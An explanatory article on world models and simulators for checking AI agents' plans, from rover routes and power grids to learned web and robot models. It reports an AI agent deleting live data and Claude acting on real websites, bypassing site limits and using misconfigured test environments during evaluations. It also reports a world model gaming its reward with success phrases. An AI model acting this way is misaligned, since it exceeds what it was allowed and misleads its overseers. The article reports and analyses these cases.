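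Anthropic's Claude planned the routes for these drives. It analysed images from orbit and data on slopes, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the engineering team then processed the commands through the rover's digital twin and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

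Engineers, not the agent, ran this check. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic attributes this correction to the review and the extra images, and doesn't mention any error that the simulation revealed.

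Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. In NASA's annotated image of the second drive, the actual path closely follows the planned one. The drives show that the procedure can work, but two are too few to estimate how often the twin would miss a bad route. The rover also steers itself around obstacles between waypoints, so the drives might have succeeded even with small errors in the plan. The 500,000 variables indicate how much of the rover's behaviour the engineers checked, but not how accurately the simulation represented the sand.

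### Power grids and the simulate function

In power-grid research, agents can check their plans in a simulator themselves. Grid2Op is an open-source platform that simulates an electricity transmission network. An agent can switch lines on or off, rearrange connections at substations, or change the output of generators. If too much current flows through a line for too long, the line disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, and this can lead to a blackout.

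The Grid2Op platform has a function, `obs.simulate`, that takes a proposed action and returns the predicted state of the grid without changing the grid the agent is controlling. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes several ways to use it. An agent can do nothing until the prediction shows an overload, and only then look for an action. It can simulate a short list of actions and take the one with the best score, or the one that keeps the grid running longest. If it simulates a sequence of actions, it carries out only the first and then plans again.

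The same documentation describes stress tests. An agent can simulate raising demand and generation by 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and prefer the action that keeps every line within its limit at the largest increase. It can also simulate disconnecting lines one at a time and count how many of these failures the grid would withstand. On a network with 186 lines, testing every disconnection adds 186 simulations for each candidate action.

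In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a power network of this size. It generates candidate actions with approximate calculations, then uses a fuller model of the power flow to simulate the next ten minutes for most of them. It compares the predicted overloads, the wasted renewable energy and the cost of changing generator output. In the final test of a 2026 competition, it kept the grid running for a full week in 189 of 208 scenarios. In the competition, 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, and the grid needs a decision only every five minutes.

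An optimiser called OptimCVXPY, one of the components that propose actions, completed 70 of 764 local scenarios when it acted alone. A controller that did nothing completed 152. The full controller, which uses the optimiser's proposals only after simulating them, completed 706. The whole difference can't be attributed to the simulation check, because the full controller also has other sources of proposals and several extra safeguards.

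Removing a single check gives a better estimate of what it contributes. During an overload, if the simulation of the chosen action ends early, the controller compares that action with alternatives over 40 minutes instead of ten. The controller completed 706 scenarios with this longer check and 688 without it. It completed 34 scenarios only with the check and 16 only without it, so the check sometimes replaced a good action with a worse one.

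The "real" grid in these experiments is another Grid2Op simulation, which makes the check look more accurate than it would be on an actual network. The check and the test use much the same physics and differ mainly in the forecasts and unexpected outages.

Language-model agents can use grid simulators too. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses faults in a simulated network. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is too high at two points, lowers the settings of some generators, and reruns the power-flow calculation to confirm that no violations remain.

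### Dry runs and copies of software

Software is unusual in that people can often run a plan on the system's own code. A *dry run* is a mode in which a command reports what it would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync can list the files it would transfer or delete. Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure from a written description, can list the resources it would create, change or destroy. An agent can apply a simple rule to this output, such as refusing any plan that would destroy a database.

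A dry run usually shows only direct effects. It may list a storage volume for deletion without showing that a customer's website depends on it. Someone may also change the system between the dry run and the real run, so the agent should run the two close together and stop if the system has changed. Many commands have no dry-run mode, because a developer has to write one for each.

Testing a plan on a copy of the whole system can reveal more problems. Suppose an agent plans to change the structure of a customer database. It can restore a recent backup to a separate machine, make the change there, run the software's tests, and compare the records before and after. These checks can catch a change that stops with an error, breaks another part of the program or loses records.

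The copy is usually smaller and less busy than the live system, so tests on it miss some problems. If a change takes 0.36 seconds on a test database of 10,000 records and the time grows in proportion to the number of records, it takes an hour on 100 million. If the database blocks new orders during the change, a plan that passed the test will stop sales for an hour.

### Wrong starting states and missing events

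A simulator with correct rules can still give a wrong answer if it starts from the wrong state. Grid2Op's documentation says that the first version of its simulate function used the last known layout of the grid and forecasts of demand and generation. If a line fails after the last observation, the simulation still treats it as working. The planning documentation also warns that poor forecasts will probably make the simulation useless.

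Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe a related fault in their own controller. During the competition, it estimated how power would shift between lines using a copy of the network that the platform never updated, so the estimates reflected the initial layout all week. They influenced which actions the controller proposed, but the rollouts used to evaluate those actions started from the current observation.

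A simulator may also leave out events that its builders knew about. Grid2Op's *Simulator* documents a separate tool for testing the grid under more extreme conditions. The tool doesn't automatically disconnect overloaded lines, run down the energy in storage units, or include the opponent that attacks lines during competitions. An agent that treats the tool's output as a full forecast could approve an action that starts a chain of disconnections.

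The competition controller's rollouts also omit surprise attacks. The benchmark schedules attacks about 32 hours apart in each of three regions, so the chance that one is due within a given ten-minute rollout is below 2%. Omitting them therefore has little effect on a typical rollout, but about 16 attacks are due over a week, so it greatly affects the controller's chance of surviving that long.

The controller compensates for this omission by using a quirk of the benchmark, which cancels an attack if any of the region's attackable lines is already disconnected. When loads allow, the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. It doesn't simulate the disconnection first. Across the 764 local scenarios, this method cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that an attacker who could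 choose another line might exploit the loss of spare capacity.

### Harms that no variable records

A plan can satisfy every precondition and reach its goal in a simulator, yet still cause harm that the simulator has no variable for. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a cooking benchmark built around this problem. In its example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The robot can carry out every action, so a validator that tracks only where things are and what the robot is holding would accept the plan, even though it would contaminate the salad.

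SIMMER's world model has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from online cooking instructions. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the definitions and people corrected them. The model tracks how contamination spreads from one surface to another on contact. Its executor checks preconditions at every step, which catches *immediate failures*, such as chopping without a knife. After the last step, it looks for *latent failures*, such as serving contaminated food or leaving the stove on.

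Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes without access to the executor. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans with no errors. Each model's 100 plans included between 29 and 56 with a latent failure.

Lu and colleagues then let GPT-5.4 act step by step and receive state updates from the executor. The average number of immediate failures per plan fell from 1.75 to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The updates included no information about latent failures, and the extra actions GPT-5.4 took to correct its mistakes gave it more chances to contaminate something. With the updates, 10% of plans were free of errors, compared with 13% without them.

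They also tried changing the instructions instead of adding feedback. When GPT-5.4 was told to track the state before each action, immediate failures fell to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it was told to look for hazards, latent failures halved to 0.55. With both instructions, there were 0.47 immediate and 0.34 latent failures per plan, and 54% of plans had no errors. In this experiment, tracking the state did little to prevent latent failures unless the model was also told to look for hazards.

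Like any other supplied simulator, SIMMER's executor can detect only the hazards that its builders defined. Hazards were easier to define for kitchens because people have long known the main dangers there. People building a simulator for a new kind of software or machine may not know what to include until something has gone wrong.

### Keeping the test copy isolated

A test copy of an online shop may still contain the real key to its payment service, and a test copy of a mailing system may still contain real customers' addresses. An agent that tests a plan in such a copy can charge real cards or send messages to real customers, even while following its instructions exactly.

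Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude acted on real websites. In one type of case, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company also found misconfigured test environments that its models had used, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

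The people who set up a copy can block its network connections by default and give it credentials that the live system doesn't accept. They can also test the isolation before the agent starts by sending a harmless request to an outside address and confirming that it fails. Telling the agent to stay inside the copy is much weaker protection, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

Isolation can make the simulation less accurate. A simulated shop that can't reach its payment service needs a stand-in, and a simple stand-in may accept every card. A plan that depends on the payment going through will then pass the test even if the real service would refuse the card. To catch this, the builders have to make the stand-in refuse some payments and return the real service's errors.

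## Learning a model from experience, and how it differs from a supplied one

People can write down the rules of chess, but nobody has written down how a towel folds in a robot's gripper or what every website shows after a click. For environments like these, developers can fit a world model to records of earlier actions and their results. A learned model can pick up effects that nobody understood well enough to program. For events missing from the records, it can only infer from similar ones.

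### Collecting records, training and testing

Each record has three parts: a state, an action that someone took there, and the state that followed. For the grid robot, fitting a model only requires counting. If the robot has driven right from the wet square 50 times and slid into the pit 4 times, the model's estimated chance of sliding is 8%, close to the true 10%. With only ten crossings on record, there is a 35% chance that none of them includes a slide. The estimated risk would then be zero, and the dangerous route would pass the check. The robot needs 44 crossings to bring the chance of recording no slides below 1%. If the true risk of sliding were 1%, it would need 459 crossings.

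Counting doesn't work for camera images or web pages, because the same one almost never appears twice. Developers instead train a neural network, which can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. This takes a lot of data, and real interaction is slow to record. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* points out that robots wear out, that labs own few of them, and that online services are hard to copy in bulk. The data also depends on how the recorded actions were chosen, since careful operators have few accidents for the model to learn from, and random actions rarely reach the later stages of a difficult task.

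During training, the network predicts the next state in each record, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to reduce the prediction error. Under *teacher forcing*, every prediction starts from a recorded state. In a plan check, however, every prediction after the first starts from the model's own previous prediction. Many developers therefore add *rollout training*, in which the model predicts several steps in a row from its own output and the optimiser reduces the error across the whole sequence.

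Developers hold back some records for testing, preferably from rooms or websites that don't appear in the training data. They give the model the first state and the recorded actions, have it predict several steps without access to the later recorded states, and compare its predictions with those states. Testing one step at a time makes the model look more accurate, because the true state replaces the predicted one before each new prediction. In a rollout, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can grow.

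A small average error doesn't guarantee useful predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that predict text, gives an example from a simulated shop. A predicted page can match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for, while a prediction in quite different words can still lead to the right click. A training method called BehR therefore scores a prediction by its effect on a fixed reference agent. The score is high if the agent would be about as likely to take the recorded next action after reading the prediction as after reading the real page.

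### Images, latent states, values or text

Suppose an agent is looking at a £40 lamp in an online shop and considers clicking "Add to basket". The developers of its world model can choose among several targets, meaning the thing that the model predicts:

| Target | Prediction after the click | What a rule or a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | A picture of the next page | Anything visible, although a program has to read the picture first |
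| Latent state | Tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers | The distance to the latent state of a goal image |
| Reward and value | No reward now, 0.8 expected later | Whether the expected reward is high enough |
| Full text | The complete text of the next page | Any item or price on the page |
| Change only | "The basket now holds one lamp and the total is £40" | The changes that the description mentions |

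Images are the easiest predictions for a person to judge, but a model that predicts images has to predict everything in view, down to the wood grain of a table. Latent prediction avoids most of this work. An *encoder*, a network that compresses an image into a set of numbers, processes each frame, and the world model predicts the encoder's output for the next frame.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would help to train such a model to reproduce the image as well. This lowered the success rate from 92% to 80% in a task of pushing a T-shaped block. One task is weak evidence, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a probing study with a similar result. That study found that latent states carry information useful for acting because the model learns to predict, not because it learns to reconstruct pixels.

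Developers can train a separate decoder to turn a latent state back into a picture for people to inspect, but the picture may contain details that the world model never predicted. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder that receives one latent state for every four video frames and generates the three frames in between. If a cup wobbles in one of those three frames, the wobble may come from the decoder rather than from the world model's prediction.

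Text predictions are readable, and they can describe either the whole next state or only what changes. Li and colleagues conclude that full descriptions suit compact environments, such as text games and short program outputs. Change descriptions suit web pages, where the code can run to thousands of words but a click may alter only a few elements. For judging actions a step or so ahead, change descriptions do about as well as full page code, but they get worse fastest as plans grow longer. This is probably because a description such as "the basket now holds one lamp" leaves out the rest of the page, which the model needs to predict what the next click will do. A system called DynaWeb deals with this by applying the predicted change to the old page to produce a complete page for the next step.

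### AlphaZero's given rules and MuZero's learned ones

The most direct comparison of a supplied model with a learned one is between AlphaZero and its successor, MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which uses a search similar to AlphaZero's but is not given the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess).

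MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, s⁰. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state:

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The third, f, takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the eventual result, v:

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The optimiser adjusts all three together. Over the next five steps, the predicted rewards should match those in the recorded game, the values should match how the game went on, and the move probabilities should match the moves that MuZero's search rated highest. Nothing in training requires the hidden state to represent the board, so the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect the result, but a person can't look at a hidden state and see which position the program is predicting.

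MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go when both programs ran 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero also used a smaller network (16 blocks of layers, against 20). Its learned model performed as well in Go as AlphaZero's perfect model with up to ten seconds of thinking time, although searches during training had lasted about a tenth of a second.

MuZero also played 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent. Searching helped less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following its learned policy without looking ahead, so its Atari scores are weak evidence that the model was accurate.

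These experiments show that a program can learn a model good enough for expert play, but the conditions were favourable. For each board game, MuZero's training drew about two billion samples, and a lost game did no damage. Robots and web agents have far fewer records, and their mistakes can do damage. The function g also returns only one outcome for each action, which is enough for chess but can't represent a floor where the robot slips one time in ten.

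### Robots that plan towards a picture

A robot in a kitchen usually has no score to predict, so DINO-WM uses a picture of the desired result instead. Its encoder is DINOv2, a network that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, and Zhou and colleagues leave it unchanged. The encoder divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which together form the latent state. A second network, the *predictor*, takes the latent states of the last few frames and the robot's actions, and predicts the next latent state.

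To score a plan, the agent rolls it out through the predictor and measures how far the final latent state, ẑ_T, is from the latent state of the goal picture, z_g:

cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

The planner tries many action sequences and favors those with the best scores. No one has to define a reward for each task, and the same model can be used for any goal that can be photographed.

In simulated tests with 50 trials per task, DINO-WM succeeded 98% of the time in a maze, 96% in a pair of rooms with a connecting door, 92% with a two-jointed arm and 90% at pushing the T-shaped block. DreamerV3, a learned model that trains partly by reconstructing images, reached 100% on both navigation tasks but only 64% with the arm and 30% at pushing. The comparison somewhat favours DINO-WM, since Zhou and colleagues trained the other models without the rewards that some of them normally use. When DINO-WM used a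 single list of numbers for the whole image instead of one for each patch, its success at pushing fell to 44%, probably because the single list lost the exact positions of objects.

Performance depended heavily on data. On the pushing task, DINO-WM succeeded in 8% of trials after training on 200 recorded runs, 48% after 1,000, 88% after 10,000 and 92% after 18,500. More runs don't help much if they lack variety. A version trained on 20,000 runs with four block shapes succeeded in only 34% of trials with new shapes.

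The learned model can also be faster than the simulator that supplied its data. For soft objects such as rope, the physics simulator took about 3 seconds per step, while DINO-WM predicted a step for 32 plans at once in 0.014 seconds. Its planner evaluated 1,000 candidate plans in 53 seconds, whereas the simulator would take about 50 minutes to run just the first step of each plan, one after another.

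*V-JEPA 2* (2025) brought this approach to real robot arms. The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on 22 million videos and images, without any robot actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm remotely. Each action is a list of seven numbers for changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The videos include failed attempts and aren't labeled with the task or whether it succeeded. The predictor's training combines teacher forcing with two-step rollouts.

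The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in the training data. After each movement, the robot took a new image and planned again. It moved its gripper to the goal position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and grasped a box in 25%. When guided by two intermediate pictures, it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. Octo, a policy that acts without a separate world model, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%. Each figure averages 20 trials, so small differences are unreliable.

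The work also compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Both trained on the same source of robot data and ran on one graphics card in one of the labs:

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Plans per round of search | 80 | 800 |
| Time to choose one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
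| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Picking up and placing an object takes up to 18 actions, so planning takes up to 72 minutes with Cosmos and about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. The difference in success could have several causes besides the target, including the size of the search, which was ten times larger with V-JEPA 2-AC because it is faster.

V-JEPA 2-AC also made errors. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the action that scored best under the model's predictions moved the gripper about 5 centimetres in the right direction. Planning again after every movement can make up for such an error. Camera placement caused a more awkward problem, because the model has to work out from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot, often without seeing the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions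 by hand before finding one that worked.

RoboJEPA, from October 2026, is a larger successor. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, about 108 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of the same fixed encoder. In the held-out test, each model saw the start of a run in an unfamiliar scene and predicted nine steps ahead from the recorded actions. The lowest error for a given amount of training computation, C, closely followed the curve

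L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that would remain however much computation went into training, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The largest models were already close to E, so with the same data and training method, making them bigger would help little.

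Longer rollouts in training helped more. In a simulated task of reaching around an obstacle, larger models trained on two-step rollouts did little better than smaller ones, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues then used ten-step rollouts and sharper images in the final phase of training. This lowered E, and larger models did reliably better at the task.

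Given a single goal picture, the largest RoboJEPA model controlling a real arm grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The earlier V-JEPA 2-AC had a higher pick-and-place rate, but it also had intermediate pictures to follow.

All three robot models return one outcome per action, so they are poorly suited to judging small risks. When several outcomes are possible, a network that minimises absolute error, like V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA, tends to predict the median. For the grid robot's wet square, the median is the charger, so such a network would never predict the pit. A network that minimises squared error, like DINO-WM, tends to predict the average, a blend of charger and pit that never occurs. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have built a related latent model that predicts probabilities, but have so far tested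 it only in theory and in toy experiments.

The planner scores a plan only by comparing its final predicted state with the goal picture, so a plan that knocks something over outside the camera's view can score as well as one that doesn't. To exclude such plans, developers would need a separate rule about what happens along the way, which is hard to write for a latent state.

### Predicting what a website or tool will do

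Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about how websites work, so developers can use one as a world model with no further training. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called WebDreamer that does this. A language model suggests several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it describes what would change on the page, then rates the predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if the action would be wrong. The agent repeats the simulation, averages the ratings and takes the action with the highest average. The agent performed best when it simulated one step ahead.

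Gu and colleagues compared several world models on three sets of web tasks. The first set, VisualWebArena, runs on private copies of websites, and the other two use live ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tries actions on the site, then resets it | 26.2 | – | – |
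| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Trying the actions for real gave the best result, but an agent can't reset a live shop after placing an order. Real trials also took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with 3 to 4 for WebDreamer. When its world model was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small language model that also reads images, WebDreamer did slightly worse than an agent with no simulation on two of the three sets. Some of the differences are also small. GPT-4o's improvement on Mind2Web-Live comes to five of the 104 tasks.

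Dreamer-7B is the same small language model after training as a world model. To collect data, a program visited random web pages and clicked, typed and hovered. A larger language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described the difference. Dreamer-7B learned from 3.1 million of these examples to write the description without seeing the second screenshot. It outperformed Qwen2-VL-72B as a world model, which is possible because Qwen2-VL-72B could see the result of each action when it wrote the training descriptions but had to predict the result when it was used as a world model. Dreamer-7B was also trained on any mistakes in those descriptions.

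Other web agents from the same period use similar predictions. According to Li and colleagues, Chae and colleagues' WMA extracts descriptions of changes from the code of web pages and trains its world model to predict them. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the current page in words, predict the next summary for each proposed action, and judge which result is closest to the goal. Success at searching for flights on live websites rose from 0% for the baseline to 32.2%. SimuRA also changes how the agent perceives pages and selects actions, so the rise can't be attributed to the world model alone. In a comparison that better isolates simulation, planning with the world model did up to 124% better than a language model reasoning step by step without one.

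Predictions are far more reliable in structured text worlds. Li and colleagues report that language models trained on recorded runs predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and SciWorld, one about science experiments. In both games, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded runs. It was still improving at 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated shop with a much wider range of pages, and at 160,000 in a test of software tools.

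*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published by the Qwen Team in June, covers seven kinds of environment with one world model. They are web search, tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the model predicts a text description of the elements on the screen. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in three stages:

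1. **Continued pre-training.** A language model reads records of how environments responded to actions, along with reference texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It needs the latter because predicting what a hospital's software returns requires some medical knowledge.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** It learns from 7,094 selected examples to reason about the next state before predicting it.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** It makes predictions for a pool of about 92,000 recorded runs. Another language model rates how well they match what really happened, and automatic tests supply a tenth of the reward.

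In the last stage, the model learned to raise its ratings without predicting better, by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This would be especially harmful in a world model used to check plans, because the model would tend to predict success for bad plans too. The team countered it with the automatic tests and by requiring an exact match wherever a response has one correct form.

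Filtering the training records can also make a model's predictions too optimistic. The Qwen Team removed screen recordings that ran into network errors or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, and Gu and colleagues filtered out failed interactions. This keeps noise out of the training data, but a model trained on few failed clicks will probably underestimate how often clicks fail on real websites.

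To test the world model, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 moments in real runs by capable agents. The model receives the true history and predicts the environment's next response. A language model then compares the prediction with the real response on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, with scores scaled from 0 to 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored about 68 on software engineering, tool calls and desktop computers, 58 on terminals, 51 on websites and 38 on web search. No other language model in the comparison did better on search, where the right answer depends on web content that keeps changing. These scores rate the quality of single-step predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 99% accuracy in text games.

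Overall, Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, scored 58.3. World-model training made more difference to a smaller version, whose score rose from 47.7 to 56.4. Some of what the model learns also carries over between environments. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal records alone raised the web search score from 20 to 32.

If a file existed before the run began, the benchmark only requires its predicted contents to be plausible. That is reasonable for generating practice environments to train agents, which is the model's main use. But the outcome of a plan that deletes data can depend on exactly what was already there. Before the PocketOS deletion, a world model that had never seen the volume's contents could have predicted a believable confirmation message and missed the loss of the live data. The Qwen Team found that simulations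 became less accurate without a detailed description of the starting state.

### Which kind of model suits which environment

| | Supplied simulator | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | Rules, events or measurements that the builders left out or got wrong | Gaps and mistakes in the records, information that the encoder discards, and imperfect training |
| How an error shows itself | Usually the same wrong result whenever the faulty rule applies | A plausible prediction that may be wrong in one state and right in a similar one |
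| Cost to build | Expert work for each environment | Thousands to millions of records, plus computing time |
| Coverage of new situations | Good wherever the same rules apply, even if nobody has seen the situation before | Good near the training data and uncertain further away |
| Updating | Edit the rule and test it again | Collect new records, retrain, and retest old abilities as well |
| Inspection by people | People can read the rules and the predicted state | People can read predicted text, but not latent states or the network's parameters |
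| Speed | Very fast for board games, seconds per step for soft objects | Milliseconds per step for a small latent model, minutes per task for a web agent using a language model |

A supplied simulator is better when people know the rules and the rules rarely change, as in board games, delivery planning and power grids. A learned model is better for cloth, cluttered kitchens and unfamiliar websites, where writing the rules would take too long or nobody knows them. If there are few records to train on, developers can use a general-purpose language model without further training, as WebDreamer did with GPT-4o, but they should first test whether its predictions improve the agent's decisions.

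In many environments, people understand only some parts well. A robot folding laundry could use a physics engine to keep its arm from hitting the table and a learned model to predict the cloth. A web agent could use a learned model to predict the next page and ordinary code to enforce a spending limit. Li and colleagues describe combinations of coded and learned models for text environments as underexplored.

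Simulators can also produce training data for learned models. All of DINO-WM's training trajectories came from simulators, as did 482 of RoboJEPA's 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Simulated data is particularly useful for accidents, which are expensive to record on real machines, but the learned model will also learn any mistakes in how the simulator models them.

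## Having the agent write its model as a program

A language model can also write a world model as a program. It reads a record of what the agent's actions did and writes code that reproduces those results. People can read this *program model* just as they can read a supplied simulator, but nobody has to know the rules in advance. Writing one also takes much less data than training a neural network, because the language model has already learned how doors, keys and board games usually work.

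### Working out a small game

Suppose an agent has to play this game without any instructions:

```
Y . # . .
P . R . G
```

P is the player and the dots are empty floor. The other symbols are coloured squares: yellow (Y), grey (#), red (R) and green (G). The agent can move the player up, down, left or right.

It starts by trying a few actions and recording the results. It goes right, up, and right again. The third action leaves the player where it was, beside the grey square. From these three transitions, the agent writes a first program:

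```
step(player, action):
    target = square next to player in the direction of action
    if target is grey: return player
    return target
```

The agent then *replays* the record by giving the program the starting position and the recorded actions, and comparing each predicted position with the recorded one. All three match. The agent guesses that green is the goal, searches inside the program for a route, and finds "down, right, right, right".

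The agent carries out this plan one action at a time, comparing each result with the program's prediction. The result of "down" matches. The program predicts that "right" will put the player on the red square, but the player doesn't move. The agent stops with two actions left in the plan and adds the new transitions to the record.

The simplest repair is to make red squares block the player too. The repaired program reproduces all five transitions, but it contains no route to the green square, because grey and red close off the right-hand side. The agent looks for another program that fits, and tries the idea that touching yellow opens red:

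```
step(state, action):
    target = square next to state.player in the direction of action
    if target is grey: return state
    if target is red and not state.touched_yellow: return state
    if target is yellow: state.touched_yellow = true
    state.player = target
    return state
```

This program also reproduces all five transitions, and it allows a seven-action route: left, up, down, then right four times. The fifth action tests the new rule by trying to move the player onto the red square. If the player moves, the agent continues to green; otherwise, it stops and revises the program again.

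The screen may not show whether the player has touched yellow, so a replay has to run each attempt from the beginning and let the program keep track of such facts.

### WorldCoder and Code World Models

Two groups developed this approach independently in 2024. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python program that met two conditions. The program had to reproduce every recorded transition and reward, and it had to be optimistic, meaning that it contained at least one sequence of actions leading from the start to a reward. The second condition rules out "red always blocks" in the small game.

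Tang and colleagues prove that an optimistic agent with an optimal planner reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions, if the environment is deterministic and at least one program in the class the agent considers is correct. D is the largest number of actions needed to get from any state to any other. K is the largest number of transitions that can each supply information the others don't. Whenever an optimistic plan fails, it produces a transition that the old program got wrong. Plans can fail this way at most K times, and each failure uses at most D actions. With D = 10 and K = 5, the limit is 60 actions.

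The guarantee no longer holds if an action is irreversible, because some states then can't be reached from others and D is infinite. Optimism can also be dangerous when actions are irreversible. The record of the small game also fits a third program, in which touching yellow kills the player. An optimistic agent goes to the yellow square anyway, because only the program in which yellow opens red contains a route to the goal. In a game, this mistake might mean a restart. If the harm could be permanent, the agent should reject a plan when any plausible program that fits the record predicts disaster.

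In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions. Model-free and model-based deep learning agents needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban already, so Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned those too. Knowing the game wasn't enough by itself, since a language-model agent that reasoned about each move without writing a program solved only 15% of basic levels.

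Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of environments in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. For each of 18 environments, a language model received a written description and, in most cases, ten recorded runs. It then wrote a `step()` function that predicted the next state, the reward and whether the run had ended. Accuracy was the share of these predictions that matched the record. The researchers then measured how well a planner performed using the program, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true simulator.

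With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs' accuracy averaged 0.91 in environments with a fixed list of actions, and the planning score was 0.81. In environments with continuous actions, such as applying a force to a joint, accuracy was 0.40 and the planning score was 0.26. Planning scores were lower than accuracy partly because the programs often mispredicted the end of a run. Successful endings are rare in the records, but a planner can't aim for one unless the program predicts it. In a separate monster-fighting game, planning with a program that was 64% accurate did no better than random play, while planning with a perfectly accurate program did as well as planning with the true simulator.

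### Playing games from their rules

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to games with opponents, dice and hidden cards. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and records of five randomly played games. Software turned every recorded transition into a test, and Gemini revised its program until all the tests passed or it had used up its budget. The agent then ran 1,000 simulations inside the program before each move.

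For games with hidden cards, the agent also needs to know what the opponent may be holding. The language model wrote a second program that generates a possible history of play consistent with everything the agent has seen. Running that history through the program model should reproduce the agent's observations, so the second program can also be checked against the record.

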